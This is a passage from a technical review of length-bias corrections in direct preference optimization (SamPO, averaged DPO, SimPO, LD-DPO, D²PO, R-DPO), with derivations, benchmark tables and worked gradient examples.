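SamPO draws tokens at random, so its results could vary with the random seed. Lu and colleagues checked this with Iterative SamPO, a version that updates the reference model during training. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with three seeds and got average lengths of 377, 372 and 378 tokens and length-controlled win rates of 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%. DPO's win rate was 23.2%, so the variation between seeds is small compared with the gain over DPO. They didn't repeat the test for ordinary SamPO, but a fixed reference model is unlikely to make the results much more sensitive to the seed.

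The choice of β matters far more. Lu and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary SamPO for one epoch at five values:

| β | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 421 | 22.92% | 22.57% |
| 0.01 | 317 | 33.12% | 24.81% |
| 0.05 | 396 | 29.99% | 27.55% |
| 0.1 | 420 | 29.06% | 27.88% |
| 0.3 | 422 | 28.46% | 28.22% |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.71% | 26.71% |

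Lu and colleagues write that a larger β means more intense training and keeps the length closer to the original model's. A larger β does keep the length closer, but it makes training less intense, because it holds the model closer to the reference.

SamPO has no length coefficient, but this table shows that it still needs tuning. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 shortened answers by 103 tokens. Training for longer also shortened them: at β = 0.1, answers were 420 tokens after one epoch and 375 after three.

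The shorter answers are also hard to describe as the removal of a bias. DPO had lengthened this model's answers by only one token, so a correction that only neutralized length should have left them near 421 tokens. On TL;DR, by contrast, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

### Human judgments of a larger model

Most tests of SamPO use language models as judges, which tend to have their own length preferences. Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on a model based on Qwen1.5-72B. They trained it for one epoch on about 480,000 preference samples. Thirty annotators then marked its answers to difficult questions as acceptable or incorrect, with 500 to 1,000 questions in each of three areas. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

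| Model | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.25 | 69.52 | 59.12 | 69.96 |
| DPO | 85.33 | 73.25 | 57.41 | 72.00 |
| SamPO | 87.50 | 83.57 | 63.61 | 78.23 |

The ten-point gain over DPO in logical reasoning is much too large to be chance variation among the questions, though the two-point gain in reading comprehension could easily be. The results are good evidence that SamPO can improve a large model, but we can learn little from them about length, because Lu and colleagues give no answer lengths for this model. They acknowledge that a binary mark is a simple measure. A correct answer twice as long as necessary would presumably still count as acceptable.

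### When equal counts still shorten answers to two words

Yamamoto and Kawahara's test shows that a model can learn a preference about length even when rewards are computed from equal numbers of tokens. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, then built 52,582 preference pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, including length.

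The trained models answered multiple-choice questions about the articles from memory. After SamPO, the model's outputs shrank to the word "Answer" and a letter. SamPO equalizes how many tokens each response contributes, but the labels in this dataset still consistently favored one style, and the model could learn that style from any number of tokens.

Its accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.3%. That gain is within the noise, since the accuracy of Yamamoto and Kawahara's own method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points across seeds. SamPO compares better with DPO, whose accuracy had fallen to 54.6% at the same learning rate after training on all the preference data. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the unequal lengths explain part of DPO's failure on these pairs, which is plausible, though the SamPO result comes from one seed.

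### Why averaged DPO uses β = 5

Some ordinary training recipes use averaging, usually under the name length-normalized DPO. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses it to train models to stick to a given set of claims. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it for OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, but keeps the ordinary summed loss for a small Llama model. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small model for mathematical reasoning. All three set β to 5, 50 times DPO's usual 0.1.

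The larger number doesn't mean that these models stay closer to the reference. If both responses have $n$ tokens, averaging with coefficient β gives exactly the same margin as DPO with a coefficient of β/$n$:

| Tokens in each response | DPO coefficient equivalent to averaging at β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 |

For 300-token responses, averaging at β = 0.1 is equivalent to summing at β ≈ 0.0003. If a model made each chosen token 2% more probable than the reference does and each rejected token 2% less probable, the margin would be 0.004. The pair weight would stay near 0.5, so the loss would keep pushing the model away from the reference almost as strongly as at the start of training. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that length normalization effectively reduces β. In its ablation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama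 3 model, adding normalization to a loss that weights tokens by attention significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

Even at β = 5, averaging constrains the model to the reference less tightly than DPO does at β = 0.1 whenever the two responses in a pair are equally long and have more than 50 tokens each. The constraint weakens as responses get longer, so a β that works for chat answers may be too small for reasoning traces that run to thousands of tokens.

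### What an averaged loss rewards

Averaging removes the token count from the margin, but that doesn't make the trained model indifferent to length. Suppose the model fits the judges' rewards perfectly. Then $\beta\bar\rho(y)$ equals $r(x,y) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Multiplying the mean log-ratio by the length to get the response's full probability gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

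The value of $c(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with rewards above $c(x)$ become more probable and those with rewards below it become less probable, with larger changes for longer responses. At β = 5, a reward 0.1 above $c(x)$ multiplies the probability of a 150-token response by 20 and that of a 300-token response by 400. A reward 0.1 below $c(x)$ divides the probabilities by the same factors. Among responses with equal rewards, the model therefore shifts toward longer ones if the reward is above $c(x)$ and shorter ones if it is below. DPO's optimum would change the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards by the same factor, whatever their lengths.

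Real training stops well before this optimum, but the formula shows that averaged DPO can make answers either longer or shorter. Prignano and colleagues write that averaging keeps the preference signal from favoring longer or shorter answers. In their results, the average response grew by 19% to 59% on all seven math benchmarks after the DPO stage. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it grew from 24,219 tokens to 32,800.

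The growth in length was not necessarily a fault, since accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks when responses could run to about 127,000 tokens. With a cap of about 61,000 tokens, accuracy fell on four of them, probably because the cap cut off more of the longer solutions. The results also can't show that averaging caused the growth. The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so if the larger model tended to write longer solutions, the labels alone could have caused it. A run with the ordinary summed loss would have helped separate these explanations.

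### SimPO and the incentive to stop early

SimPO also averages over tokens, but it has no reference model. Its reward is the mean log-probability of a response, and its margin is

$$\Delta_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right) - \gamma$$

where γ is a target by which the chosen response should win. PyTorch's documentation gives a typical β of 2.0 to 2.5. These values look similar to the 5 used in averaged DPO, but they multiply a different quantity. In averaged DPO, every log-ratio starts at zero. In SimPO, the margin at the first step already depends on how predictable each response is.

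This difference is relevant to an objection in REFA, a 2024 paper whose method also trains without a reference model. The paper argues that length normalization can reward a model for shortening weak responses. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text precedes them, so longer responses tend to have a higher mean log-probability. Training to lower the mean log-probability of rejected responses can therefore succeed partly by making weak responses shorter instead of less likely.

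In a fixed dataset the rejected responses can't change length, but the predictability of responses still affects the pair weights. Suppose the mean log-probability is −0.8 for the longer response and −1.0 for the shorter one. At β = 2.5, ignoring γ, the pair starts with a weight of 0.38 if the longer response won and 0.62 if the shorter one did. R-DPO has the same starting weights at λ = 0.01 and a gap of 50 tokens, so SimPO can contain an unintended length penalty.

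Some of Lu and colleagues' results fit this. Their SimPO model averaged 15 tokens per answer on HH-RLHF, and some answers were just "Sure!". On TL;DR its summaries averaged 32 tokens and won only 33% of comparisons with the SFT model. One summary described a man's "recurring sexual dreams" although he had written that the dreams weren't sexual. The settings may partly explain these results, because SimPO did much better with Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* also found that SimPO had unexpected problems on data that didn't come from the model being trained.

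Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities answers much of the objection, because predictability then cancels at the first training step, but it may not keep cancelling as training continues. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) finds that DPO changes a model's predictions more at the start of a response than at later positions. If training raised the log-probability of the first 150 tokens by 0.03 each and of the next 150 by 0.01 each, a 150-token response would have a mean log-ratio of 0.03 and a 300-token response only 0.02. Averaging would then give the shorter response the higher reward, and so would SamPO in expectation, because it samples from both the early and late tokens of the longer response.

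## Discounting the tokens beyond the shared length: LD-DPO

SamPO and averaging reduce the influence of every token in the longer response. LD-DPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces the influence of only the tokens beyond the shared length, called the tail. It multiplies their log-probabilities by a tail weight ω between 0 and 1. The likelihood-derivative argument behind the method doesn't hold, but the loss may still work for other reasons.

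### Two forms of the modified likelihood

Let $m$ be the shared length and $p_t$ the probability that the trained model gives to token $t$ of a response. LD-DPO replaces the probability of the response with

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_t \prod_{t=m+1}^{|y|} p_t^{\,\omega}$$

The shorter response has no tail, so its probability stays the same. Splitting each $p_t$ in the shared part into $p_t^{\,\omega}\,p_t^{\,1-\omega}$ gives the second form:

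$$\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_t^{\,\omega} \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_t^{\,1-\omega}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of two probabilities, that of the whole response and that of its first $m$ tokens. If the reference model's probabilities get the same treatment, the margin becomes a weighted average too:

$$\Delta_{\text{LD}} = \omega\,\Delta + (1-\omega)\,\Delta_{\le m}$$

Here $\Delta_{\le m}$ is the DPO margin after cutting both responses to $m$ tokens. The loss is plain DPO when ω = 1 and DPO on the truncated pairs, with their original labels, when ω = 0.

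The ω = 0 case resembles SamPO, except that it always takes the first $m$ tokens of the longer response instead of a random sample. This avoids sampling noise, but the model never learns from mistakes in the tail. If the sums include end tokens, both methods still train the model on where the shorter response stopped. In LD-DPO, that response's end token is within the shared length, so it keeps its full weight at any ω.

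Liu and colleagues interpret the factor $p_t^{\,1-\omega}$, which they remove from the tail, as the "verbosity preference" and the remaining $p_t^{\,\omega}$ as other preferences. The algebra doesn't support this reading, because it splits every tail token's probability using the same exponents, whether the token is padding or corrects an earlier error.

The score of a response also depends on the response it is paired with. A 300-token response has 150 tokens beyond the shared length when paired with a 150-token response, and none when paired with a 400-token one. So, as with SamPO, the loss can't in general fit one fixed reward per response.

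### The gradient, token by token

Write $c_t$ for the weight of token $t$, which is 1 up to the shared length and ω beyond it. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{LD}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta_{\text{LD}})\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big]$$

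For a 300-token response paired with a 150-token one, the token weights at ω = 0.5 sum to 225 and 150, compared with 300 and 150 in DPO. R-DPO changes only the pair weight, while LD-DPO also changes the direction of the update because it gives tokens beyond the shared length less weight.

The discount also affects the pair weight once the log-ratios have moved away from zero. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* plots the DPO loss during training for 1,000 random pairs. The loss was large when the chosen response was the longer one and small when it was the shorter one. Lu and colleagues' account, in which long chosen responses have overestimated rewards, predicts the opposite. We would expect this pattern if training had made most tokens less probable. According to *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library, DPO does typically widen the margin by making rejected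 responses less probable rather than by making chosen ones more probable.

A larger loss means a larger pair weight, so DPO could plausibly come to favor long winners this way after the first steps. One example is a pair with responses of 300 and 150 tokens, where every token has become 2% less probable and β is 0.1. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.57 if the longer response won and 0.43 if it lost. With ω = 0.5 applied to both models, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46.

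### Does the discount apply to the reference model?

The margin compares the trained model with the reference model, but Liu and colleagues write the modified likelihood only for the trained model. Read literally, the loss would discount the tokens beyond the shared length for the trained model but count them in full for the reference model. Yet they also write that only the shared part counts at ω = 0, which is true only if the discount applies to both models.

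TRL offers LD-DPO through the `ld_alpha` option, which is off by default and accepts values from 0 to 1. Hugging Face describes it as a weight on the "verbose token log-probabilities" and says that 0 masks the tokens beyond the shared length, but doesn't specify whether the weight also applies to the reference model's log-probabilities.

The choice matters a great deal. Let $N$ be the negative log-likelihood of the tail under the reference model:

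$$N = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If both models get the discount, every margin starts at zero, as in DPO. If only the trained model does, the longer response starts with an implicit reward of β(1 − ω)$N$, and

$$\Delta_{\text{one-sided}} = \Delta_{\text{LD}} \pm \beta(1-\omega)N$$

with a plus sign if the chosen response is longer and a minus sign if the rejected one is. The reference model is frozen, so this offset never changes and acts only through the pair weight, exactly like R-DPO's length term.

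The size of the offset depends on how predictable the tail is. At β = 0.1 and ω = 0.5, a tail with an average negative log-likelihood of 1 per token gives the same offset as R-DPO with λ = 0.05. If the model gives each tail token a probability of about 0.9, the equivalent λ is only 0.005. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* finds that prediction probabilities rise over the course of a response, reaching as much as 0.9, so both values are realistic.

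Liu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for UltraFeedback. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, switching from DPO to ω = 0 changed the average raw difference in log-probability by +18.37 in pairs with a longer chosen response and by −13.68 in pairs with a longer rejected one. If the two trained models gave the tails similar probabilities, these numbers are close to the average $N$. The one-sided loss would then start with these pair weights at β = 0.1:

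| ω | Longer response chosen | Longer response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The longer response wins at most 56% of UltraFeedback pairs. At ω = 0.5, the net weight in its favor would be 0.56 × 0.29 − 0.44 × 0.66, or about −0.13, so the first updates would favor shorter answers. If the discount applied to both models, the net weight would be +0.06, the same as in DPO.

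The reported lengths fit the one-sided loss better. In all six of Liu and colleagues' settings on AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the reference model's and SamPO's were longer, even though SamPO equalizes the token counts completely and LD-DPO at ω = 0.5 would equalize them only halfway. R-DPO, which has an explicit length term, gave shorter answers in five of the six. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that much of LD-DPO's effect in these experiments came from an unstated length penalty.

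Such a penalty would grow with the negative log-likelihood of the tail, so 100 tokens of boilerplate, which are easy to predict, would incur a smaller penalty than 100 tokens of specific facts. A penalty meant to discourage padding should penalize the boilerplate more.

Users can tell whether an implementation of LD-DPO applies the discount to both models or only to the trained one by checking the loss before the first update. On a single pair of responses of unequal length, the loss should be log 2, or 0.693, if the discount applies to both models, and lower or higher if it applies only to the trained one. The average over a batch is less informative, because offsets of opposite sign partly cancel. The truncation limit also matters. TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default, and two responses that both exceed the limit have no tokens beyond the shared length to discount.

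### The sweep over ω

Liu and colleagues varied ω for Llama3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Answers became much shorter as ω fell from 1 to 0.5, and only slightly shorter below that. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench peaked at 0.5. They argue that 0.5 already removes the verbosity preference, and that smaller values discard useful preferences expressed in the tail.

The falling scores do suggest that tails contain useful information. If the loss is one-sided, length may flatten for another reason. Pair weights can't go below 0 or above 1, and pairs with long tails approach these limits early. For a tail with $N$ = 60, the weight when the longer response won is already 0.05 at ω = 0.5, so a smaller ω can hardly reduce it further. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep at other values of β, though they encourage others to. In the one-sided loss, the offset is proportional to β, so the best ω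 could well change with β.

### Discounting only one response

An ablation on the same model applied the discount only to chosen responses or only to rejected ones. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Discounted responses | AlpacaEval 2 tokens | Win rate | MT-Bench tokens | Arena-Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 393 | 40.21% | 323 | 560 |
| Chosen only | 352 | 43.39% | 302 | 526 |
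| Rejected only | 351 | 42.23% | 283 | 523 |
| Both (LD-DPO) | 308 | 44.00% | 247 | 485 |

Only one response in a pair can have a tail, so the chosen-only discount affects only pairs where the longer response was chosen, and the rejected-only discount affects only pairs where it was rejected. The two effects should therefore roughly add up. They do on AlpacaEval 2, where the separate discounts shorten responses by 41 and 42 tokens and the full method shortens them by 85. On Arena-Hard, the separate reductions are 34 and 37 tokens, and the full method's is 75. (Liu and colleagues report the last figure as 55, but the lengths they report give 75.) The match is looser on MT-Bench, where the separate reductions are 21 and 40 tokens and the full method's is 76.

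The one-sided loss would explain the rejected-only result, which seemed puzzling earlier because pushing down long rejected responses less should make answers longer. Discounting a long rejected tail would start the pair with a negative margin and raise its weight from 0.50 to about 0.66, so the model would learn more from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. That could easily outweigh the smaller push on the tail.

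If so, the ablation is no longer evidence that long rejected responses bias ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that the discount redirects training toward the short chosen response. They could still be right, and rerunning the ablation with the reference model's tail discounted too would distinguish between the two explanations.

### The length sensitivity coefficient

The best ω differed between models, and Liu and colleagues interpret it as reflecting each model's sensitivity to length. They define the length sensitivity coefficient as 1 minus the best ω, and argue that more capable models have lower coefficients because they respond more to real human preferences and less to length.

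| Model | Best ω | Coefficient | MT-Bench score before DPO | Length-controlled win rate before DPO | Tokens added by DPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.35 | 23.46% | 35 (8%) |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.36 | 38.28% | 67 (21%) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.95 | 34.09% | 64 (17%) |

Three models are far too few to establish this. Three coefficients in random order would match a given capability ranking one time in six. The ranking also depends on the benchmark, since Qwen2 is ahead of Llama3 on MT-Bench but behind it on AlpacaEval 2. The best values of ω for these two models differ by only 0.1, the step size of the grid, and a repeated run might reverse them.

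The best ω was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the three base models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, than for their chat versions. This is the best support for the claim, but developers had already given the chat versions preference training, so capability isn't the only difference.

The coefficient's name is also misleading. A model that is more sensitive to length during DPO should gain more length from it, but Llama2-13B-Chat has the highest coefficient and the smallest increase in length. Liu and colleagues note that ignoring the tails changed the raw log-probability difference more for Llama2-13B-Chat than for Llama3-8B-Instruct. But the gap between the models is small, and it may only show that Llama3 predicts the tails better. The coefficient is best treated as a tuning result for one dataset and one β.

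### Discounting by position instead

D²PO, the method that *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* proposed in 2025, also gives later tokens less weight, but ignores the length of the partner. With $\rho_t$ as the log-ratio of token $t$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D²PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

The decay rate γ is slightly below 1 and is unrelated to SimPO's γ. The discount applies to both the policy and the reference model, so all margins start at zero.

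At γ = 0.98, the weight halves about every 34 tokens from the start of the response. The weights sum to 47.6 for a 150-token response and 49.9 for a 300-token response, so D²PO gives the two nearly equal total weight without comparing their lengths. A 50-token response has a total weight of 31.8. D²PO also discounts later tokens when both responses are the same length, a case in which LD-DPO is identical to DPO.

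D²PO has a cleaner derivation than LD-DPO because each response's score does not depend on the response it is paired with. D²PO is the exact counterpart of DPO for an RLHF objective in which both the reward and the KL penalty shrink by a factor of γ with every token. The derivation assumes that judges discount later tokens in the same way.

The paper also bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the optimal one when later tokens count in full. Write $G = (1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ for the total weight of a response of $H$ tokens, $R$ for the largest possible reward per token and $D$ for the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. The bound is

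$$2R\,(H - G) + 2R\,D\,G^2$$

As γ rises, the first term falls and the second grows. For a fixed $D$, the bound is lowest at $G = 1/(2D)$, so if $D$ is below $1/(2H)$, the best choice is γ = 1, which is plain DPO. The paper's conclusion that the best γ must lie strictly between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't follow. For long responses, a γ of 0.98 would be optimal at a $D$ of about 0.01.

By default, the decay also begins at the start of the prompt, so the first response token has a weight of only 0.13 after a 100-token prompt and 0.02 after a 200-token prompt. This acts like lowering β, more so for longer prompts. The default scored much better than starting the decay at the response, so part of D²PO's benefit may come from the smaller effective β.

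The results for plain DPO support this suspicion. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model to be trained wrote five responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. The table gives average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2 (apparently in characters) and length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Reference | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
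| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 1,971 (40.13%) | 1,971 (47.60%) | 1,937 (49.93%) | 1,705 (53.54%) |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 1,566 (47.23%) | 1,737 (53.43%) | 1,948 (57.05%) | 1,950 (59.71%) |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 1,879 (47.71%) | 2,081 (53.32%) | 2,160 (57.29%) | 1,853 (62.07%) |
| Gemma2-27B-Instruct | 1,633 (48.13%) | 1,786 (53.66%) | 1,990 (59.05%) | 1,893 (60.52%) |

The abstract reports that LD-DPO gains 5.9 to 8.8 points over DPO. That range is for the three smaller models, compared with DPO at β = 0.1. DPO does better at β = 0.01, and compared with those runs, the three models gain 2.7 to 4.8 points and the 27-billion-parameter model gains 1.5.

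D²PO gave significantly shorter answers than DPO at β = 0.1 for only two of the four models, although the paper says that it shortens answers significantly. It removed 113% of the added length for Mistral-NeMo but increased the added length by 125% for Gemma2-9B. Llama3 had no added length to remove.

On the original UltraFeedback pairs, DPO slightly shortened the answers of Llama3, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-NeMo. With D²PO at γ = 0.98, answers were longer than with DPO for Llama3 and Gemma2-9B but shorter for Mistral-NeMo. At γ = 0.95, a stronger discount, all three models wrote longer answers than their reference models. In LD-DPO, by contrast, a stronger discount shortened answers.

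One possible reason is that strong decay leaves little training signal about when to stop. Even if the prompt's tokens aren't counted, the end token of a 300-token response has a weight of 0.002 at γ = 0.98 and almost zero at γ = 0.95. In LD-DPO, the shorter response's end token always has full weight, and a one-sided discount would add an explicit preference for short answers.

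## The same preference pairs under each loss

R-DPO, averaging, SamPO and LD-DPO all change the same margin, so one preference pair is enough to show how they differ. In this example, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Training has raised the average per-token log-probability of both by 0.02, and β = 0.1. Apart from the few experiments named below, the claims in this section come from reasoning about the formulas, not from training runs.

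### A longer winner and a longer loser

Under DPO with β = 0.1, a chosen response of 200 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 per token has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 200 × 0.02 = 0.4. The rejected response has 100 tokens with the same log-ratio per token, so its reward is 0.2 and the margin is 0.2. R-DPO with λ = 0.005 adds 0.5 for the 100 extra tokens, which raises the margin to 0.7. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens gives 0.02 for both responses, so the margin is zero. SamPO's margin is also zero in expectation. LD-DPO with ω = 0.5 on both the policy and the reference model gives the last 100 chosen tokens half weight, so the margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the preference labels are swapped, each nonzero margin changes sign.

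| Loss | Margin, longer response chosen | Pair weight | Margin, longer response rejected | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| R-DPO (with length term) | 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.7 | 0.67 |
| Averaging | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SamPO, expected | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| LD-DPO | 0.1 | 0.475 | −0.1 | 0.525 |

Because the DPO margin of 0.2 reflects only the number of tokens, it is a gap that Prignano and colleagues want to remove by averaging.

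If LD-DPO discounts only the trained model's tail, the margin and weight depend on how predictable the tail is. When the reference model gives each tail token a probability of about 0.9, the margin for the longer winner is 0.63 and the weight is 0.35, close to R-DPO's. When the tail tokens have an average negative log-likelihood of 1, the margin is 5.1 and the weight is 0.006, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

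### Which tokens carry the gradient

The pair weight is only part of the update. Multiplying it by β and by the token's own weight gives the coefficient on each token's log-probability gradient. For the pair with the longer winner, these are:

| Loss | Chosen, tokens 1–100 | Chosen, tokens 101–200 | Rejected, all 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.045 | +0.045 | −0.045 |
| R-DPO | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.033 |
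| Averaging, β = 5 | +0.0125 | +0.0125 | −0.025 |
| SamPO, expected | +0.025 | +0.025 | −0.05 |
| LD-DPO | +0.0475 | +0.024 | −0.0475 |

(In any single SamPO step, a random half of the chosen tokens get +0.05 and the other half get nothing.)

The main difference between the methods is that R-DPO reweights whole pairs and keeps every token, while SamPO, averaging and LD-DPO change how much each token counts relative to the others. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so R-DPO can affect length only by changing how much each pair counts relative to the others.

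A batch of two pairs, one where the longer response won and one where it lost, shows that balance. The next table sums the coefficients over all the tokens of the longer response in each pair, both for tokens that have become 2% more probable and for tokens that have become 2% less probable.

| Loss | Tokens 2% more probable: push up / push down | Tokens 2% less probable: push up / push down |
|---|---|---|
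| DPO | 9.0 / 11.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| R-DPO | 6.6 / 13.4 | 8.5 / 11.5 |
| SamPO | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| LD-DPO | 7.1 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 7.1 |

DPO leans against long responses in the first state and toward them in the second. LD-DPO does the same, but less. SamPO doesn't lean either way, and R-DPO leans against long responses in both. So R-DPO opposes length even when the labels are evenly split, whereas SamPO only stops token counts from tipping the balance. (These sums treat every token's gradient as equally important and pointing the same way, so they are only a rough guide to the real update.)

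### Why SamPO can give a long winner more weight

In the worked example, SamPO gives the longer winner a weight of 0.50 and DPO gives it 0.45. This looks odd for a method meant to stop the model from learning mostly from long winners. For a chosen response of $n$ tokens and a rejected one of $m$, with $n > m$, the difference between the margins is

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\,(n-m)\,\bar\rho(y_w)$$

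SamPO's expected margin is therefore smaller, and its pair weight larger, whenever the long winner's tokens have on average become more probable. Lu and colleagues describe this situation as an overestimated reward, and lowering the overestimate raises the pair weight. SamPO still reduces the total push on the long winner, from 9.0 to 5.0 in the example, but only because it uses half the tokens.

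The effect is more general if training does what it should. Suppose chosen tokens have gained 0.02 and rejected tokens have lost 0.02. DPO's margin is then 0.6 and SamPO's is 0.4, whichever response is longer, so SamPO gives both pairs more weight. It also takes a larger change per token to satisfy SamPO. The pair weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, and the change in each token's log-probability needed to get there is:

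- 0.067 for DPO
- 0.08 for LD-DPO
- 0.10 for SamPO
- 0.20 for averaging at β = 5
- 0.05 for R-DPO if the longer response won, and 0.083 if it lost

At the same β, SamPO should therefore move a model further from its reference than DPO does. Ferrara and colleagues' measurements on MultiPref fit this. The KL divergence per token was 0.044 for SamPO and 0.033 for DPO with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.022 and 0.018 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SamPO's answers were also longer than DPO's. The longer response won most of the judgments in that dataset, and under SamPO the model would keep learning from those pairs for longer. This is a plausible explanation for the longer answers, but nobody has tested it.

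Yamamoto and Kawahara tested SamPO on pairs built from questions about articles, nearly all of which are like the swapped pair. The rejected response was longer in 98–99.5% of them, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 on average. SamPO shrank the model's answers to two words. They suggest this happened because sampling stopped the loss from pushing the long rejected responses down in proportion to their length, which left only the pull toward the chosen ones. They note that this explanation is untested, and the formulas don't support it, since SamPO pushes down as many rejected tokens as it pushes up chosen ones. The chosen responses to multiple-choice questions also averaged 61 words and included reasoning, so a pull toward them alone should have produced longer answers. KTO, which scores responses individually and doesn't equalize token counts, also shrank the answers to two words.

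### Two responses of equal length

If both responses have 200 tokens, R-DPO's length term is zero, SamPO keeps every token, and LD-DPO has no tail to discount, so all three are identical to DPO at any λ or ω. Averaging over tokens gives the same margin as DPO with β divided by 200.

SamPO gives the same loss as DPO on equal-length pairs only if it never samples the same position twice. Yamamoto and Kawahara's implementation meets this condition and redraws the positions at every step. Equal-length pairs are a good test of such code because any difference from the DPO loss is a bug.

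On equal-length pairs, all the losses train the model to prefer the better answer at least as well as DPO does. For example, if two answers are both 200 tokens long but one is dense and the other is half filler, the model can learn to avoid filler without any length correction. But the corrections can't help if answers start to grow for some other reason, because raising λ has no effect when every pair in the dataset is equal in length.

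### A long solution with the decisive step at the end

Suppose the 200-token response is a correct solution to a math problem, the last 20 tokens contain the step that makes it correct, and the 100-token response is wrong. The right lesson is to make those 20 tokens more probable. At the first training step, when all log-ratios are zero, the coefficients on them are:

| Loss | Coefficient on the decisive tokens |
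|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 |
| R-DPO, λ = 0.005 | 0.038 |
| SamPO, expected | 0.025 |
| LD-DPO, ω = 0.5 | 0.025 |
| LD-DPO, ω = 0 | 0 |
| D²PO, γ = 0.98 | about 0.001 |

DPO does best here. R-DPO learns the same preference more slowly because it attributes part of it to length. SamPO learns the preference on average, but with noise. Each draw contains about 10 of the 20 tokens, usually between 6 and 14.

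LD-DPO at ω = 0.5 trains the model twice as strongly on the opening as on the step that mattered, and at ω = 0 it fails completely. D²PO nearly fails too, even if its decay starts at the response rather than the prompt. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that at γ = 0.98 the weight drops below 0.02 after position 200, so the decay works much like truncating responses at a fixed length.

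The ranking changes if the long response is the rejected one and its only mistake is near the end. R-DPO then does best, with a coefficient of 0.062 on the mistake, compared with 0.05 for DPO. LD-DPO at ω = 0 does harm because it lowers the probability of 100 correct tokens and gives the mistake no weight.

Liu and colleagues' benchmarks show no clear sign of this problem. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 3.55 on MT-Bench's math category with SamPO and 5.30 with DPO, but that category has only about ten questions. On GSM8K, which has about 1,300, SamPO and LD-DPO both scored 83.8%, slightly above DPO's 82.7%. This isn't a direct test, because the models trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset, rather than on pairs of long solutions.

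### A good answer followed by padding

Suppose the chosen response is a good 100-token answer followed by 100 tokens of padding, and the rejected response is a worse 100-token answer. The model should learn from the good answer but not from the padding.

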